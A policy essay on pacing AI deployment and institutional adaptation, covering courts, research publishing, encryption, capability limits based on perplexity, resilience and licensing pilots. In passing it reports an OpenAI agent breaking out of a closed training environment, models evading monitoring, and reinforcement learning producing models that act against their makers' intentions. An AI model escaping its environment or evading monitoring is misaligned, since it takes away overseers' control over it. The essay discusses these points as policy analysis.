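More evaluators would not be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so auditors have no standard to apply. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the steamboat inspectors' pressure test, and Cotra thinks companies should publish more of their evidence so that outside researchers can develop one.

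### Quick rules and slow capacity

| Institution | How fast has the load grown? | How long does it take to add capacity? | Can AI help it keep up? | Can the damage be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | Filings without lawyers up 55% after ChatGPT | Years or decades for judges | Partly, by sorting cases | Often, by refiling or appeal, unless a deadline has passed |
| arXiv and conferences | arXiv doubled in two years, STOC in one | Years to train reviewers | Yes for correctness, less for importance | Mostly, since authors can resubmit or withdraw papers |
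| Universities | British students' use for assessed work up from 53% to 88% in a year | Months for supervised exams, longer for new courses | Perhaps, with AI oral exams | Not easily, once students have graduated |
| Encryption | Deadlines brought forward by five years | Months for software, a decade or more for some devices | For code, but not for hardware | No, for messages already copied |
| AI evaluation | Length of tasks models can do doubles in four to seven months | Unknown until there are agreed tests | Yes, but the checker may share the model's flaws | Perhaps not, for a catastrophe |

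Institutions have responded most visibly to the flood of papers, but its damage is the easiest to repair. A mediocre paper on arXiv wastes some readers' time, and a good one that STOC rejects can go to another conference. Encryption and AI evaluation are more worrying, because mistakes there may be permanent and more money alone cannot speed up some of the work.

Institutions can write rules far faster than they can build capacity. arXiv's cap took effect the day it was announced, and STOC rewrote its submission rules within one conference cycle. These rules reduce the load or shift some of the work to the people who create it, but they add no moderators or reviewers. Legislatures have the same problem when they pass AI statutes before anyone is ready to enforce them. Courts have fewer quick rules available, because they can't make someone with a valid claim wait to file just because others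 have already sued. No one can cap the number of mathematical discoveries that weaken a cipher, either.

A quick rule helps most when an institution uses the time it gains to adapt. SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, paused new papers about AI topics in November 2025. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), wrote that the pause lasted about three months and was meant to ease the pressure on moderators, push authors towards other outlets and give the server time to write a policy. SocArXiv published the policy in March 2026. It could turn away a whole subject, which arXiv could hardly do with computer science.

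CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, will limit submissions according to reviewing capacity from 2027. Each person may be an author on only one paper whose authors all lack the publication record needed to review other people's work. Groups that want to submit more papers will therefore have to include people who can share the reviewing. The rule could shut out some capable newcomers, and a group might add an established researcher's name to qualify. But the limit rises with the number of available reviewers, whereas arXiv's cap stays at two papers a month however many moderators it finds.

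## Arguments and proposals for pacing AI deployment

CVPR ties the number of papers it accepts for review to the number of people who can review them. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a similar link for AI in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies could go beyond each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

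### Limits on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models after one of its agents broke out of a closed training environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company argues careful developers will fall behind unless all developers follow the same rules. The first limit OpenAI proposes would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

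Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability p, then over N pieces

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is called the pretraining loss because pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

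Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but thought a limit based on loss had three drawbacks. One is that loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

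Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose one piece of text in 200 contains a Z and the model gives each of those pieces a probability of one in a trillion. Its perplexity on ordinary text would rise from 4 to about 4.6, but it would lose almost none of its ability.

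Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

How much a cap would slow progress is uncertain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among models anyone can download, scores at a constant perplexity still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best models. If the result holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. These companies would probably also put more effort into the second stage once the first was capped.

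Larsen and colleagues still think a cap would do some good as one of several measures. Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on the OpenAI post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description so far, since Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. But OpenAI did give something up by publishing the scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that doing so shows competitors where the company stands.

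Capability limits would mainly help the people who test and monitor AI models, and would do much less for courts and universities. Chatbots much weaker than today's were enough to raise the number of lawsuits filed without lawyers, and more people would start using existing chatbots even if companies never released a better model.

### Organisations as the speed limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, the products built on them, and people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but they expect the economic effects to take decades because the later stages are slow.

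*AI as Normal Technology* compares two systems that learned by trial and error. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each improvement had to be safe enough to try on real roads before it could produce the data for the next. Other knowledge is hard to gather because nobody in an organisation has written it down. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, summed up his advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", so he would like useful AI to spread faster than it does.

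Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when the goal becomes protecting existing arrangements, citing bans on legal advice from AI as an example. They propose reforming slow institutions instead. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for instance, they would ask whether trials can be made faster.

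This position is weakest on misuse, because a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They still prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to restrictions on what companies may release. Governments could enforce nuclear treaties because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore delay misuse by a few months at most, and governments would have to keep tightening them.

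One of their examples of resilience is software security, where programs that search for flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone could get these programs, so defenders used them to fix the flaws. Against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

But they also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the American government has become bad at all three. This is a larger problem for their position than they acknowledge, because building resilience is itself an adaptation with a lag. If it takes five years, a restriction that gains a few months helps only those who have already started.

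*The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (2026), a post on the blog Cognition Café, argues that societies have lost their ability to absorb shocks. Some evidence is consistent with this: the United States has not enacted a broad increase in federal judgeships since 1990, and Americans take part in fewer local groups than they did in the 1960s. But handwashing norms changed within months in 2020, and the EU regulated AI faster than Parliament regulated cotton mills. Testing the claim would require measuring the same society's capacity to absorb shocks at two dates, which nobody has done.

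The worry is more immediate where institutions have always been weak. *At a time when AI is fast becoming infrastructure*, an expert essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, predicts that people in these places will turn to AI for guidance and support because they have no human alternative. They may cope better for a while, but nobody will be building the clinics and advice offices they lack.

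### The costs of waiting

Delaying a new technology can lead to more deaths when it is safer than the one it replaces. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. Roughly 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If self-driving cars could take over a tenth of the driving and would cause half as many deaths per mile, each year of delay would lead to about 2,000 more deaths. Public pressure tends to favour delay even when it is more dangerous, because people can identify someone killed by a self-driving car but not those whom the cars would have saved.

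Delay can also help rivals. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, supports some of the policies they propose, but for the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unlike earlier technologies that the United States must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

This is a strong argument against one country limiting the capability of its own models, especially those that find flaws in software. Altman and Brockman answer that the limits should be shared, which works only if companies in rival countries join. The argument is much weaker against pacing particular uses of AI. If Ohio waits two years before letting AI decide benefit claims, some claimants get slower service, but no foreign power gains anything.

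### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to classify the alternatives to restriction. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they started from the problem that controlling who has a capability gets harder as more developers can build it, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent.

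People can adapt to a harmful use of AI at three stages. They can avoid the use by making it less likely, defend against it so that it causes no harm, or remedy the harm afterwards.

Suppose criminals use AI to imitate people's voices and make 10,000 calls a year asking relatives for money. If 5 percent of the calls succeed and the average victim loses $4,000, the total loss is

10,000 × 0.05 × $4,000 = $2 million.

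Prosecutions might halve the number of calls (avoidance). Banks might halve the share of calls that succeed by holding large transfers for a day (defence). Police might recover half of the stolen money (remedy). Together, these half-effective measures would reduce the loss to $250,000, an eighth of what it was.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response and carry it out. They call a society resilient if it can keep doing this. For steamboats, 28 years passed between the first failed bill and working inspections. The framework is least useful for irreversible harm, which can't be remedied, so avoidance and defence have to work the first time.

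### What each instrument can do

The proposals act on different clocks, so they can fail for different reasons and often work better together.

| Instrument | Clock it acts on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Slows spread | Other developers catch up |
| Licensing in steps | Slows spread and speeds up response | Misses rare or slow harms |
| Liability | Speeds up response | The company may be unable to pay |
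| Temporary tax on automation | Slows spread | Firms abroad may not pay it |
| Retraining | Speeds up recovery | Places may open after workers have given up |
| Age limits | Slow spread in one group | Easy to evade |

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a few users before everyone else. Brockman calls the result a "defenders window", according to a 2026 policy post by OpenAI. Maintainers of important software can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. A few months is long enough to update a web browser, but far too short to replace the controllers in a water system.

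Utah is trying out licensing in steps. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

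Those steps can miss rare errors. If doctors find no serious error among n patients, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3/n, which is 3 percent for 100 patients and 0.6 percent for 500. But a system that makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 5,000 has only about a one in ten chance of making one among the first 500. This is probably acceptable for acne creams, but a state that wanted to license AI to prescribe heart medicines would need far more patients in each step.

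Utah also defines its steps by number of patients rather than by time. If 50 people a day used the service, it would pass the 500th patient in ten days, before anyone could know whether the first patients' skin had improved. Adding a minimum time for each step would solve this. Still, the scheme has an advantage that few of the historical laws had, because evidence about the system accumulates as fast as its use.

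Liability can work before a legislature acts, because courts can apply existing law. Families sued Character.AI about two years after it opened, more than a year before California's law on companion chatbots took effect. But the company is now bankrupt, and people with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors. Requiring AI companies to carry insurance would help, and it would give insurers a reason to check the products, as they did with factories.

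A tax can slow automation or raise money to help people recover from it. The temporary tax in Lehr and Restrepo's model raises the price of automation, so firms adopt it more slowly. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a tax on AI profits, a public wealth fund and a four-day week, according to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman's new 'social contract' for AI*. In simple economic models, a tax on profits does not change the price at which a company earns the most, so it would not slow adoption. It would raise money for retraining and other help.

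Age limits fit the evidence that early exposure does the most harm, but Australia's experience suggests they do little if most children ignore them. In one respect, an AI company can enforce an age limit more easily than a social network can. A chatbot's value to a child depends less on whether friends use it, so a child who obeys the limit gives up less.

### Does evidence from slow technologies apply?

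Most of the evidence for pacing comes from mills, motors, telephones and imports, which spread over decades. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) likened AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, which did not transform every household overnight.

The comparison between AI and earlier technologies holds best for how people adapt. Careers, schooling and building a legislative majority take about as long as they ever did, however fast a technology arrives. Evidence about how long societies took to respond and recover should therefore apply fairly well to AI. This is a reason for concern, because those were the slow stages.

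The argument holds much less well for how fast AI spreads, because ChatGPT, unlike electricity, needed no new wires. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is different from use. They note that 40 percent of American adults took up generative AI within two years, compared with 20 percent for personal computers within three, but object that this comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each. They are right about firms, but a teenager with a companion chatbot, a student with an essay to write or a fraudster needs no organisation to change first, so the evidence from factories barely applies to them.

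Earlier technologies, such as steamboat boilers, also stayed the same long enough for people to study them, and no case from before computers shows how institutions cope with a technology that changes too fast for that.

The most hopeful difference is that AI can speed up adaptation itself. It can sort court filings, examine students and rewrite old code, all of which used to wait for people. Its effect depends on how much of the delay consists of that kind of work. If an adjustment takes A years of work that AI can do s times faster, and B years of anything else, the total time becomes

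A / s + B.

Suppose a new drug needs five years of research and seven years of trials. If AI does the research ten times faster, the drug takes seven and a half years instead of twelve. If AI does it a thousand times faster, the drug still takes just over seven. This is why Kapoor and colleagues want to redesign the trials. Most of the time that faster research doesn't shorten is spent waiting for side effects to appear, for opponents to reach agreement or for people to trust a new arrangement. Some of that waiting is wasteful, but some of it lets people find out whether the change was a good idea.

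AI could also lengthen B, because opponents of a change can use it too. A company could use AI to write thousands of objections to a proposed rule as easily as an agency could use it to answer them.

### How good are the forecasts?

Ogburn thought people could adapt in advance if they had enough foresight. But when the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that nearly all had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much.

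Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July, at least five months earlier than forecast. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI would solve only 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. It had solved 94 percent by September.

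So a government that planned around the consensus would have prepared too late, and planning around company leaders' forecasts would have worked better. But eighteen months of unusually fast progress is not enough to justify a general rule, and forecasters have often erred in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the scientists who founded the field in 1956 hoped to make significant progress towards general AI in two months with ten people. Todd also scored forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue, which are easier to check than forecasts of its effects on courts or schools, and people who predict a capability correctly can still be wrong about its effects.

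Institutions can rely less on forecasts by deciding in advance what they will do when something happens, without predicting when it will. Utah's pilot works this way, since each step begins at a set number of patients. A federal court could do the same by getting approval now to hire more clerks once 30 percent of plaintiffs have no lawyer. If the trend since ChatGPT's release continued, that would happen in 2028. If chatbots improved faster than expected and it happened next year, the court would already have approval.
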